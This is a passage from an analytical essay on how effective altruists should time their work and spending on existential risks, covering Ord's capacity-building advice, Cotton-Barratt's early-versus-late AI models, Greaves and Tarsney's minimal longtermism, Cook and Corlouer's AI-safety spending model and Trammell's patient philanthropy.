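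Another reader made a similar objection in 2014, arguing that if most AI safety research was more than 20 years away and AI arrived in ten, someone working on safety in 2014 would have done a larger share of the total. The objection is sound if AI arrives early, but if it arrives late, starting early brings no such advantage, because other people would have solved the same easy problems in the meantime.

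### Looking back at the advice

Ord took his dates from a survey of 174 experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The experts' median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among those who belonged to a group of the hundred leading AI researchers. Ord concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. That was a generous reading, because an expert who names 2040 as the 50% date also gives a 50% chance that it happens sooner. Ord also thought there might well be more existential risk in the 22nd century than in the 21st, which would give general capacity even more time to be useful.

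The survey is now old, and many forecasters expect powerful AI well before 2040. Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world is 2038, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), a summary of a long interview. His threshold is more demanding than the survey's. His date is close to the survey's, but it is 12 years away, while the survey's was 26 years away when the survey was done.

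In April 2023 a newsletter for the effective altruism movement listed the essay among its "Timeless Classics", after it had come up in conversations about AI timelines. In January 2026 Toby Tremlett reintroduced it to readers and asked whether the movement had divided its resources well since 2014. Readers could vote in a poll on whether the movement should have invested more in community growth over the past decade, at the expense of research.

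Three respondents to the poll under Ord's essay explained their answers. Mjreard leaned towards more growth, arguing that the movement still had too little talent and power for the largest problems and had several times drawn people and money away from projects that were growing well. But Mjreard was hesitant to criticise what had been a marked success too confidently. Ulf Graf thought it might have been worth copying the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages students at universities such as Harvard to choose meaningful careers over highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre's answer was based largely on a belief that people who expect powerful AI very soon have too much influence on the discussion.

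These replies are weak evidence, because three people can't represent a movement and readers of the movement's own discussion site probably like the idea of it growing. The poll was also narrower than Ord's advice, which covered money, influence and skills as well as the number of members.

The history of AI is a better test, and it supports Ord's point about nearsightedness. His example in 2014 was research to make self-improving AI safer. In the interview with Wiblin, he contrasted two pictures of how AI might improve itself. In the older one, a single program keeps rewriting its own code and becomes superintelligent before anyone can step in, so its makers must specify human values perfectly in advance. In the newer one, thousands of researchers and AI systems improve AI together, starting with coding and simple experiments, and people can correct problems as they appear. Someone who spent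 the decade after 2014 working on the older picture would have prepared for a situation that now looks less likely.

Another of Ord's examples is that many current AI systems reason in ordinary language before they answer, so researchers can read much of the reasoning and look for signs of trouble. He thought earlier writers on AI safety would have found this miraculous. Research on monitoring this reasoning would have been almost impossible to plan in 2014, but it is now an obvious thing to work on.

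Ord is not a neutral judge of his own advice. He also doubts that self-improvement will lead to an intelligence explosion, and someone who expects one may think the older research has kept more of its value.

It is harder to say whether growth deserved the extra effort. The people who joined Dafoe's new field of AI governance can now work on problems that nobody had described when the field began. But some of the growth came from research. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which appeared in the same month as Ord's essay, analysed particular ways AI could go wrong and also persuaded many people to work on the problem. The book was both direct research and movement building, so its success doesn't show which of the two deserved more effort.

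Ord's advice for 2014 does not depend much on the survey being right. Even if the decisive danger had come in 2026, 14 years before the experts' median, an hour of growth in 2014 would have been worth 3.5 in the worked example and an hour of direct work 0.35. The two would have been equal if one growth attempt in ten had succeeded. Only someone who expected much shorter timelines or a much lower success rate would have had a clear reason to reject the advice.

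But people can follow such advice for too long. Ord asked for quantitative models of the timing problem, and eight years later Cook and Corlouer (2022) built one for funders in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing risks from AI, and in some cases up to 35%, but estimated that the actual rate was at most 3%. So on their model, funders in 2022 were holding back too much of their money, which was their most flexible resource. Better timing would have helped only moderately, though. In most cases their best schedule did only 5% to 15% better than spending just the interest on the capital. Ord's factors of ten apply to single hours of badly timed work, and a funder who spends steadily avoids the worst of those losses.

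The decade that Ord set aside for more capacity building ended in 2024, so by his own schedule the balance should already be moving towards direct work. He still favours some slow projects. He told Wiblin that the possibility of AI arriving too soon might reduce a five-year project's expected value by 20% or even 50%, but that the project would still be the better choice if its impact were otherwise 10 or 100 times larger. He now puts less weight on any single date, and wants the community as a whole to prepare for every plausible one. Individuals don't have to hedge this way and should pursue the opportunities they have, whether that means continuing useful direct work this year or taking a rare chance to build an institution over ten years.

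## The case for working on particular risks now

There are reasons to do a good deal of direct work now, even though Ord's schedule leaves most of it to people who will be closer to the danger and able to see it better. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that preventing human extinction would have clearly lasting effects, while most other ways of improving the distant future depend on guesses about very long chains of events. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that only people alive now can deal with a danger that comes early, and that such a danger will have received much less work than one that comes late.

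### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney grant the usual longtermist argument that reducing existential risk is extremely important because the future is so large, but they think it supports only "minimal longtermism". On this view, philanthropists, talented people choosing a career and some policymakers should put far more resources into reducing existential risks from technology. The total might still be less than 2% of world output.

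"Expansive longtermism" goes much further. It holds that there are many very different ways to greatly improve the far future, and that far-future effects matter most in nearly every choice people make. It adds that this would stay true for decades even if the world put more than half its output into improving the far future. Greaves and Tarsney think this view may be right, but they find the arguments for it much more speculative.

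Some advocates of working on particular risks now doubt that there are many ways to improve the far future, because the effects of present actions become harder to predict over time. Extinction is an exception because it has a clear "lock-in" mechanism: an extinct species stays extinct. We can know that an extinction this century would still matter in the year 3000 without forecasting that year's politics. A reformer who hopes that a better constitution will improve life in the distant future has to assume much more, including that dozens of later generations will keep it.

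In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney lists the requirements for a lasting improvement. It must make the world significantly better, people today must be able to bring it about, and it must last once in place. The worse alternative must also be lasting, because otherwise the improvement would soon have come about anyway.

Suppose a campaign wins a new constitutional right. Each year there is a 1% chance that a later government abolishes it, and a 1% chance that the country would have adopted it if the campaign had failed. The campaign then makes a difference for about 50 years on average. The chance of recovering from extinction is close to zero, because nobody would be left to undo it.

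### How permanent survival is

Preventing extinction this century may only postpone it to the next, because humanity would remain at risk. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that longtermists often ignore this background risk, and that correcting this and two other mistakes greatly lowers leading estimates of the value of reducing existential risk.

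For example, suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction in every century from now on. Humanity would then survive nine more centuries on average. Eliminating the risk in this century alone would raise the average only to ten. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would add a tenth of a century, whereas cutting every century's risk by a tenth would add 1.1 centuries, or 11 times as much.

If the danger continues at this level, general capacity that lasts for centuries would be far more valuable than a one-off success against a present danger. This changes if humanity is in what longtermists call a time of perils, a dangerous period after which the risk falls to almost nothing. Surviving the next century or two would then secure a very long future, and direct work on today's dangers would contribute most to that survival. Minimal longtermism depends on something like a time of perils being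 at least fairly likely.

Another objection is that extinction isn't the only event with permanent effects. William MacAskill argues this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. On these estimates, preventing human extinction would mostly affect who lives there, and might be worth 75% less than it first appears.

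MacAskill also describes ways a society could make its values permanent. A dominant government could train an AI to enforce its constitution, put it in charge of the police and army, and store copies of it in many places. The government could then use the original to check that later versions hadn't changed. Leaders who never died could have a similar effect. All this depends on AI far more capable and controllable than today's, which he thinks is reasonably likely within our lifetimes.

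His argument is a particular problem for people who work on AI because they think only extinction has predictable long-run effects. An AI that killed everyone might go on to build a large civilisation of its own. To call that a loss for the distant future, we have to judge one kind of civilisation better than another, and sceptics say we can't make that sort of judgement.

MacAskill's reply weakens the claim that extinction is unique, but it gives only limited support to building general capacity, because the events on his list are themselves specific. Someone worried about a permanent AI-enforced dictatorship can work directly on preventing one instead of relying on general improvements such as better schools.

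### What Greaves and Tarsney concede

General capacity can also prevent extinction, and when it does, the effect lasts as long as if a targeted project had done it. So the argument from permanence is mainly an argument against plans to improve values or institutions for their own sake over millions of years. The relevant doubt about general capacity is whether schools, forecasters or diplomats would reduce existential risk by enough to justify the cost.

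Greaves and Tarsney accept that several kinds of indirect work would probably reduce the risk of catastrophe. Better education would help voters better understand nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and would produce more capable scientists and officials. Better forecasting would let people see dangers sooner and in more detail, for example by predicting when advanced AI will arrive and who will build it. Improving people's moral character, or how powerful institutions make decisions, should lead those people and institutions to act more vigorously against these risks.

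Some indirect work targets one particular danger. For example, preventing a war between great powers would lower the risk from nuclear weapons, and governments could try to do this by containing regional conflicts, protecting democracy or encouraging cultural exchange. Some people are also convinced by an argument for bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to the minimum international standard. Under most of the risk estimates used in that argument, this would save more lives per dollar than bed nets, even counting only the lives saved by preventing extinction.

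They are less sure about economic growth, since it could raise existential risk as easily as lower it. They also note that education and peace already attract a lot of money because they help people now, so one more donor may achieve little. They make exceptions for long-term forecasting and for health systems in poor countries. Overall, they think there is a highly plausible case for giving at least some of this indirect work a higher priority. This is a large concession, and it means their view offers little support for funding only targeted projects.

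How long targeted work should keep its priority depends on how much good it does now. Greaves and Tarsney imagine a world that can spend money only on reducing existential risk or on present consumption, with logarithmic returns to both. It now spends about $1 billion a year on reducing the risk. If an extra dollar spent this way does ten times as much good as giving it to someone in extreme poverty, that world should spend about 0.25% of its output on reducing existential risk. If the dollar does 10,000 times as much good, the share rises to 71%. Greaves and Tarsney believe some longtermists hold views close to the first ratio and others close to the second.

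Even the lower figure is about 250 times the spending they assume, so both imply a large increase. But they think the best targeted projects may run out fairly soon. After that, the best way to reduce existential risk might be to improve things people want anyway, such as competent government, a working economy and a well-educated public. On this view, people would do the best targeted projects first and turn to general capacity later, roughly the reverse of Ord's order.

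### Why early dangers get less work

Cotton-Barratt wrote his report partly in reply to Ord. He accepted the reasons for building capacity early but added that nobody knows when the dangers will come. An earlier catastrophe or some other unforeseen event may therefore ruin preparations for a distant danger before they are of any use.

If a danger arrives in 50 years, many people will have a chance to work on it, including some who are still children. If it arrives in five years, nearly all the work will have to come from people who can already do it. If the work has diminishing returns, an extra hour therefore does more good when the danger arrives sooner.

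Cotton-Barratt built two simple models to see whether this could outweigh the lower probability of an early danger, using AI safety as his example. In the "soon" scenario, S, people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years of 2015. In the "later" scenario, L, they first have to do so in the 50 years after that. He left out the possibility that it takes longer.

### The first model

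Let p(X) be the probability of facing problem X, and m(X) the probability that one more unit of work solves it. The value of that unit is

v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

The first section showed why a field with many separate problems may have logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt's 2014 post *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* reaches the same result for a single problem. Suppose some fixed amount of work would solve it and anything less would achieve nothing, but nobody knows the amount. It could be anything from x to y units, and each doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it. The chance of success with z units of work is then

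ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

and one more unit adds 1 / (z × ln(y/x)).

For example, a problem might take anywhere between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years to solve. An extra researcher-year adds about 0.14 percentage points to the chance of success if 100 will be spent anyway, but only 0.014 points if 1,000 will be. The formula works badly when people know more about how much work the problem needs. If part of the job is routine and will certainly take 1,000 researcher-years, the first 900 can't solve the problem.

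So m(X) is proportional to 1/r(X), where r(X) is all the work that people will do on problem X before they need a solution. Some work done today will turn out to be beside the point because of nearsightedness, so Cotton-Barratt multiplied by n(X), the relevance of present work. That gives

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

There should also be a term for how widely a problem's difficulty could range, but he left it out because it makes little difference. Even if one problem's difficulty could span six orders of magnitude and the other's only three, the term would be at most 2.

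Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, then supplied estimates of each ratio. They discussed the first ratio beforehand but not the others. The last row of the table is for the second model.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of each scenario | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of work done now | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
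| r(L)/r(S) | Total work, past and future | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work already done | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. An extra unit of work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as one on the later scenario, even though the later scenario was four or five times as likely.

This comparison covers only direct work. Someone who could use an hour today to recruit people who would later do ten equally useful hours of research would still do better to prepare for the later scenario. The model rules this out by assuming that work done now doesn't affect how much work other people do, an assumption Cotton-Barratt considered particularly questionable.

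### The second model

So he tried the opposite extreme, in which work attracts more work. Suppose people have done h units of work on a problem, and the total grows exponentially at a rate g. After T years, the total is h × e^(gT). If someone adds one unit today, the total after T years becomes (h + 1) × e^(gT), which is larger by a factor of (h + 1)/h at every later date.

Under logarithmic returns, benefit depends on the logarithm of the total, so the extra unit adds ln((h + 1)/h), which is very close to 1/h when h is large. The date T has dropped out. It no longer matters how much work people will do in future, because the extra unit grows along with everything else. The comparison becomes

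v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

and the medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Now work on the later scenario is worth about one and a half times as much.

### Why the answer changes

Because the median researcher thought the later scenario about 4.5 times as likely, work on the early scenario has to be more than 4.5 times as effective to be the better choice. In the first model it is 15 times as effective. A factor of 10 arises because people will eventually do much more work on the later scenario, and a factor of 1.5 because present work is more relevant to the early one. In the second model it is only three times as effective, because future work no longer reduces the value of an extra hour. The only remaining advantage is that people had so far done less work on the early scenario.

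The truth is probably somewhere in between. Good research does attract people, but growth levels off, and money often arrives because of outside events, such as a new technology or an accident, regardless of what the early researchers did. Cotton-Barratt thought the second model's unrealistic assumptions about growth made it too favourable to the later scenario. The model also treats the two problems as separate, although much work on one would help with the other. He didn't know in which direction this biased the result.

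### How easily the results reverse

With the most extreme estimate of every ratio, the first model's result can be as low as 0.12 or as high as 153, and the second's as low as 0.17 or as high as 17. Those combinations are unlikely, but less extreme estimates can also change the answer. With the median ratio of probabilities, 19 of the 25 combinations of the relevance and resource estimates favour early work in the first model, some only narrowly. In the second model, the two highest estimates of past work are enough to favour early work, as is any probability ratio above one in three.

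The first result is therefore somewhat more robust than the second, but neither is secure. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that replacing one researcher's figures with another's might change a definite preference for early work into one for later work.

Because value depends on 1/r, the resource ratio should be estimated using the average of 1/r rather than one divided by the average of r. Suppose people will do either 10 or 1,000 units of work on the later problem, with equal probability. The average is 505 units, but an extra unit is worth as much as it would be if the total were certain to be about 20, because the 10-unit case contributes far more to the average of 1/r. Using the expected amount of future work therefore makes extra work on the later problem look less valuable than it is.

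Both models also depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If marginal value were instead inversely proportional to the square root of total work, the first model's 3.3 would become 0.22 × 1.5 × √10, or about 1.04, and the advantage of early work would almost disappear.

Returns could even increase at first. Cook and Corlouer assumed that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, on which a small effort achieves very little and the largest gains come in the middle. Success in a neglected early scenario might then be so unlikely that a funder should save for a later one. In their model, saving was only occasionally the best plan, even for people who expect AI soon. It was best only when prospects were poor now, had a good chance of becoming much better within a few decades, and there was little risk of some other disaster in the meantime.

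### The models after 2015

The estimates date from 2015 and reflect the views of a few researchers in Oxford. More than half of the "soon" period has passed, and many forecasters have become much less confident that AI will come later. If the ratio of probabilities were 1 and the other terms were unchanged, the models would give 15 and 3, and both would favour early work. But far more people now work on AI that may arrive within a few years, which should lower the other ratios. The formulas remain useful, but anyone who applies them today needs new figures for every term and a new dividing line between soon and later.

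The formulas may also need another term. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They accept that the earliest scenario is the most neglected, but add that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the rest of the future is likely to go well. By their estimates, a future without a takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. That difference would have lowered Cotton-Barratt's 3.3 to between 2.2 and 2.5. Their figures are guesses, and they say the order could have been reversed if they had made the estimates on a different day.

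More time would also allow resources to grow. The effective altruism movement has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and at that rate it would have two to six times as many resources after eight more years. Forethought concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably concentrate on early scenarios, while funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. This seems sensible, since researchers can't save their working hours for later the way donors can save money.

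### Separate efforts for early and late

Cotton-Barratt concluded from the models that neither kind of work looked several orders of magnitude better than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one scenario would often be better than a typical one in the other. The results also weakly suggested that people should give more attention to early scenarios.

He suspected that they would neglect these scenarios without a deliberate effort. Even if a 1% chance of early AI is a reasonable estimate, the work will look wasted afterwards 99 times out of 100, and it is hard to ask someone to spend 20 years on that. He also saw a danger in doing too much of this work, because a movement that seems certain that AI is about to arrive may look foolish if it doesn't, and then struggle to get attention for the more likely later scenarios.

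When a reader asked in the discussion under his announcement, *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, what work on early AI would look like, he suggested studying the designs most likely to produce advanced AI, finding ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values in case AI could learn them easily. He allowed that all three might prove useless. The last suggestion looks fairly far-sighted now that developers routinely train models on people's judgements of the models' answers, so nearsightedness doesn't make all early direct work useless.

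Cotton-Barratt proposed a portfolio of separate efforts for early and late scenarios, instead of one strategy that tries to suit both. People preparing for early AI would do direct work and could make assumptions about what the AI will be like, so that they at least have solutions for some cases. Those preparing for later AI would put much more of their effort into attracting attention and bringing new people into the field. A portfolio also lets people do what fits their position. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney recommends that staff at leading AI companies concentrate on early scenarios and high-school students on later ones, even if they agree about the probabilities.

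## The case for saving money to spend later

Money is the most flexible of the resources that Ord wanted people to build up early. Philip Trammell, an economist who worked on this at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, thinks many donors should save far more than they do, possibly for longer than a human lifetime. He calls this patient philanthropy, and he developed the idea in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) and explained it in a long interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020).

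### What a patient donor gains

American shares have returned about 7% a year after inflation over the past century. At that rate money doubles roughly every ten years and grows about a thousandfold in a hundred. But the cost of doing good may also rise, so a donor has to compare the two rates.

Trammell expects the interest rate to be the higher of the two, because most people are impatient. Suppose people will be a little richer next year, so making someone better off by the same amount will take 4% more money. Investors who cared equally about both years would accept 4% interest. If they demand 6%, the extra two points compensate them for waiting. A donor who cares equally about people in both years also earns the 6% but doesn't need to be compensated for waiting. Her money does about 2% more good for every year she holds it, or roughly seven times as much after a century.

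Land prices reflect the same impatience. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land. Someone who buys a plot and sells a hundred-year lease on it therefore gets the land from year 100 onwards for about a tenth of its price.

*A simple case for patient philanthropy* applies this reasoning to cash gifts for the poor. If doubling a person's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them, waiting does more good whenever investments grow faster than the recipients' incomes. Global shares have returned about 5.2% a year after inflation over the last 125 years, while income at the 10th percentile worldwide has risen by 2.62% a year over the last 35. If both rates continued, a small gift would do twice as much good if invested for 28 years as it would if given now, and 12 times as much if invested for a century.

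Donors also learn while they wait. Two hundred years ago no donor could have known to buy bed nets against malaria, because nobody knew that mosquitoes spread it. In 2015 GiveWell listed three charities that it thought were 5 to 10 times as effective as giving cash. By 2018 it listed seven, at 5 to 15 times. But somebody has to pay for the learning, and Trammell would pay early for research that might change when donors should spend. If research affects only what they will buy in a hundred years and takes 20 years, he thinks they can wait until year 80 to start it, when they would have much more money.

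His remaining reason is that now is probably not the best time to spend. Since a fund may not last indefinitely, he thinks this century would not have to be the most important in all of history to justify spending now. It would only have to be the most important of the next ten or so, but he wasn't convinced that it is.

Trammell's argument also applies to some movement building, which he counts as investment provided that the new members will save or recruit others rather than spend everything the next year.

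### Why it matters what other donors do

Patient donors rarely fund a cause alone. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) studied two funders who want the same public good but differ in patience. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything until its money runs out, and only then does the patient one start spending.

His formulas give the date of the handover. Suppose the two funders start with equal sums, returns are logarithmic, and the impatient funder discounts the future at 5% a year and the patient one at 1%. If both had to fix their plans at the start without seeing the other's, the patient funder would take over after about 36 years. If the impatient funder can move first, she spends faster because she knows the patient one will pay later, and the handover comes after 24 years. Patient donors therefore partly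 subsidise impatient ones, but they still do better by waiting than by spending at the same pace.

A patient donor's best strategy can be to wait a very long time before spending. In a comment on *Phil Trammell: the case for ignoring the world's current problems*, Trammell estimated a wait of about 50 years for a perfectly patient donor who shares a narrow cause with one equally rich funder of ordinary impatience. For a donor who wants to raise human consumption in general, he suggested perhaps a thousand years. He thought such a fund would probably not last that long, but that waiting would still have the highest expected value.

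The same model applies to laws that force charities to spend. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2021 would have set payout requirements for donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money for later gifts. Trammell found that a small patient funder surrounded by impatient ones would give up almost its whole budget to escape a minimum spending rate. The impatient funders have already paid for the best current work, so the patient funder's forced spending adds little, and its money is gone by the time theirs runs out.

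### The simplest spending rule

Even a perfectly patient donor should usually spend something each year, because the money may become useless. Humanity may die out, a government may seize the fund, or its trustees may abandon its purpose. Let δ be the yearly chance of losing the money's value in one of these ways, and r the yearly return on investments. Let γ measure how fast marginal value falls as spending rises, so that at γ = 2 a doubling of spending cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter. With a constant δ and r, Trammell's formula for the best share of the fund to spend each year is

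share = (δ + (γ − 1) × r) / γ

Logarithmic returns are the case γ = 1, and the formula then reduces to

share = δ

So if there is a 2% chance each year that the money becomes useless, the donor should spend 2% a year and invest the rest. If there is also a 10% yearly chance of a decisive event that makes the fund useless, such as the arrival of AI that settles humanity's future for good or ill, the best rate rises to 12%. In the first year, a $100 million fund would spend $2 million at the lower rate and $12 million at the higher one. With a 5% return, the fund would grow by about a third in ten years at the 2% rate and shrink by about half at the 12% rate.

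Suppose the fund's investments double its savings by next year. Each dollar saved becomes two, but all the other savings double as well, so the fund will spend twice as much that year. Under logarithmic returns to spending, each of those dollars does half as much good. The two effects cancel exactly at any rate of investment return, which is why the rate has dropped out.

They don't cancel for other values of γ. With a 5% return and a 2% yearly chance of loss, the best spending rate is 3.5% if γ is 2 but only 1.25% if γ is 0.8. If γ is 0.6 or lower, there is no best rate, because spending more slowly is always better. A donor who thinks marginal value falls slowly therefore has a much stronger reason to wait.

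For a sole funder with logarithmic returns, spending 5% a year when the best rate is 2% is as bad as losing 44% of the fund at the start. Spending 2% when the best rate is 12% is as bad as losing 62%.

The rule applies to everything donors could spend, including the present value of their future income, and to all patient donors together. A young professional with small savings can therefore give away much more than 2% of them. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that donors in the effective altruism movement seemed to be spending about 5% of their assets a year, which he thought a little high. He thought there was about a one in three chance that, after another five years of work on the question, he would regret recommending more saving.

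### A model of spending on AI safety

The simple rule assumes that each year's spending does its good that year. This assumption fits cash gifts better than AI safety. Research paid for in 2022 may still be useful in 2040, and nobody will know whether it was enough until powerful AI arrives. Cook and Corlouer built their 2022 model for this situation.

In one model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for reducing risks from AI, and can invest it or spend it on research or influence. Research includes technical knowledge and skilled researchers, and influence means some control over how companies develop AI, through personal contacts or laws. Both have diminishing returns. Doubling a year's spending raises that year's gain by 23% for research and 15% for influence. Research loses about 3% of its value a year, but influence loses half its value in under three years, because the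 leading developers change.

Research and influence together make up what Cook and Corlouer call preparedness. The chance that AI goes well rises with preparedness at the time AI arrives, following the S-shaped curve described earlier. The funder wants the spending schedule that gives the highest average chance of success across all the dates when AI might arrive.

The model's inputs date from October 2022. Cook and Corlouer assumed that about $4 billion was available for AI safety, out of a movement's total wealth of roughly $32 billion. More than half of that total belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fortune vanished weeks later when his exchange FTX collapsed. Cook and Corlouer expected the money to grow by 20% a year at first and 8.5% later. For comparison, they cited Metaculus, a forecasting website where the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with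 broadly human abilities, was 2040. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, and about some for only that long.

The table gives the best average yearly spending for 2022 to 2030 as a share of capital. If AI had arrived in 2022, its chance of going well would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table shows a range where Cook and Corlouer gave more than one figure.

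| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Actual spending was about 3% or less, below every figure in the table. In most cases the best schedule split the money about evenly between research and influence.

Shorter timelines always raise the best spending rate, because money has less time to grow before the funder needs results. Greater difficulty can raise or lower it. If AI will probably arrive by 2030 and the problem is hard, the funder must spend fast to have any chance of reaching the steep part of the curve. With two or three decades left, early spending on a hard problem achieves little, and the funder does better to let the money grow first. On an easy problem, the funder is already near the steep part, so spending produces results sooner.

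The simple rule gives lower figures than the model. A median date of 2040 for AI's arrival, seen from 2022, corresponds to a yearly chance of about 4%. Adding the 2% that Cook and Corlouer allowed for other catastrophes gives 6%, half the model's 12% for a medium problem. Part of the gap probably arises because research lasts, so early work counts whenever AI arrives.

Few funders are sure of any of these inputs. In November 2022, Cook added a version that drew nearly all of them at random from plausible ranges. In that version, the best fixed spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He warned that he had used few samples, but these results are better guidance for an uncertain funder than the 35% in one corner of the table.

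Cook and Corlouer found that a warning before AI arrives raises the best rate of spending before the warning, even though the funder could then spend its reserve when it matters most. They tested two warning periods. With six months' warning, in which the funder manages to spend a tenth of the remaining money, the expected chance of success was 36% higher than with no warning. With a year's warning and a fifth of the money, it was 56% higher. Early spending may be worth more in these cases because they assumed that money buys very little new research in a crisis, with each doubling of spending adding only about 3.5%, and that earlier research and influence make late efforts more productive. A donor who plans to spend in the last months therefore needs people and contacts in place well before then.

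In an alternative model, the funder has a growing stock of resources, including people, skills, trust and money, and can use them up on direct work that soon goes out of date. This model is closer to the general choice between capacity and direct work. When the median forecast for AI's arrival was 2040 or 2050, the best plan used up no more than about 3% of the stock a year at first, compared with 5% to 10% when it was 2030. So a funder can have good reason to spend money quickly while still putting most of it into capacity. The initial rates were low partly because the forecasts gave AI almost no chance of arriving in the first few years.

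Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was how it handled research by people the funder doesn't pay. If companies, universities and governments do plenty of good safety work, when the funder spends its money hardly matters. A funder using the model today would also have to replace nearly all of its sums and dates, which are outdated.

### Whether the money will still be useful

A fund that waits for a century may lose its money or its purpose. Trammell took a quick look at foundations and religious orders of the past thousand years and tentatively put the combined risk at half a percent a year, which implies an average lifespan of about 200 years. Some medieval orders that took vows of poverty owned palaces two centuries later. Other institutions may keep to their original purpose for too long. ScotsCare, a London charity, still helps poor Scots in the city, although far fewer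 of them need it than when it began. If the combined yearly risk is higher than the couple of percentage points that a patient donor gains from other people's impatience, waiting is no longer worthwhile for ordinary gifts.

Trammell replied that uncertainty about this rate favours saving, and the simple rule supports this. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the best starting rate of spending is 1.8%, well below the average risk of 5%, because most of the fund's expected benefit comes from the case where it lasts. He said the same about investment returns, but there the argument is weaker. An even chance of earning nothing or 10% a year for a century gives about 50 times as much money on average as a steady 5%. This advantage disappears if the good done grows with the logarithm of spending, because a fund that earned 10% would have so much money that extra dollars would do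 little good.

Bouchard (2025) argued in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* that there may be much less need later. If saving a life costs $5,500 today, a donor with $10 billion can save about 1.8 million lives. Invested at 7% for 100 years, the money would grow to $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries are by then as rich as the United States is now, saving a life may cost $7.5 million, so the larger sum would save only about 1.2 million lives.

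This result depends on the cost of saving a life rising only slightly faster than savings grow, at about 7.5% a year in the example against a return of 7%. If the cost reached only $4.7 million, waiting would save more lives. Bouchard acknowledged that the comparison is highly sensitive to guesses about growth. The example can't show that waiting is worse, but it is a good reason not to assume that waiting is always better.

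Bouchard also asked why donors should invest on behalf of poor people who could have the money now and invest it themselves if they wished. Trammell answered in December 2025 that people are impatient and care too little about their descendants, so donors should be more patient on poor people's behalf than poor people would choose to be. He added that his argument doesn't require waiting exactly 100 years, only that spending at some later date is probably better than spending now, until patient donors supply a large share of the funding. Bouchard thought it paternalistic for donors to make this choice for poor people, and thought governments would outlaw patient foundations if they ever became very rich. Trammell agreed that such considerations might outweigh his central point, but thought they probably didn't.

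The two were mostly discussing global poverty, where a donor who waits can still help somebody, but some chances to prevent an existential catastrophe never return. Trammell noted that it is easier to spend savings later than to recover money already spent, but he accepted that this doesn't hold for a missed chance to prevent extinction. He also argued that interest rates already reflect dangers that everyone knows about. If people saw a 1% yearly risk of extinction, they would demand about 1% more interest, and saving would be as attractive as before. This argument works for gifts that raise people's incomes. But investors demand the extra interest because they themselves may not live to spend the money, so the rate doesn't measure the value of preventing extinction.

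*A simple case for patient philanthropy* acknowledges that there is no comparable evidence on how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. Another post, *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later*, tentatively favours spending now over saving, whether people expect the decisive period soon or much later. Oddly, it is slightly more favourable to saving for those who expect it soon. One possible reason is that someone who expects a crisis in eight years may want to keep a reserve for the last three.

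### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge, whose members are mostly entrepreneurs who promise part of their gains to charity, started a fund in October 2021 to invest money and give it away later. The fund started with $1 million, according to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*. According to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page, it now has about $3.25 million and initially invested in a cheap index fund of global shares. It will become independent after ten years or when it reaches $100 million, and would have to double roughly every year to reach that sum before the ten years are up. Trammell sits on its management committee.

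Founders Pledge describes the fund as an emergency fund for humanity, to be spent when exceptional opportunities appear, which may be centuries from now. Until then, the fund makes one grant a year, of less than 1% of its assets, to keep its managers in practice. In September 2025 it gave $5,393, about 0.17% of its assets, to METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Founders Pledge presented the year's low spending as a success, since the fund exists to save money for later.

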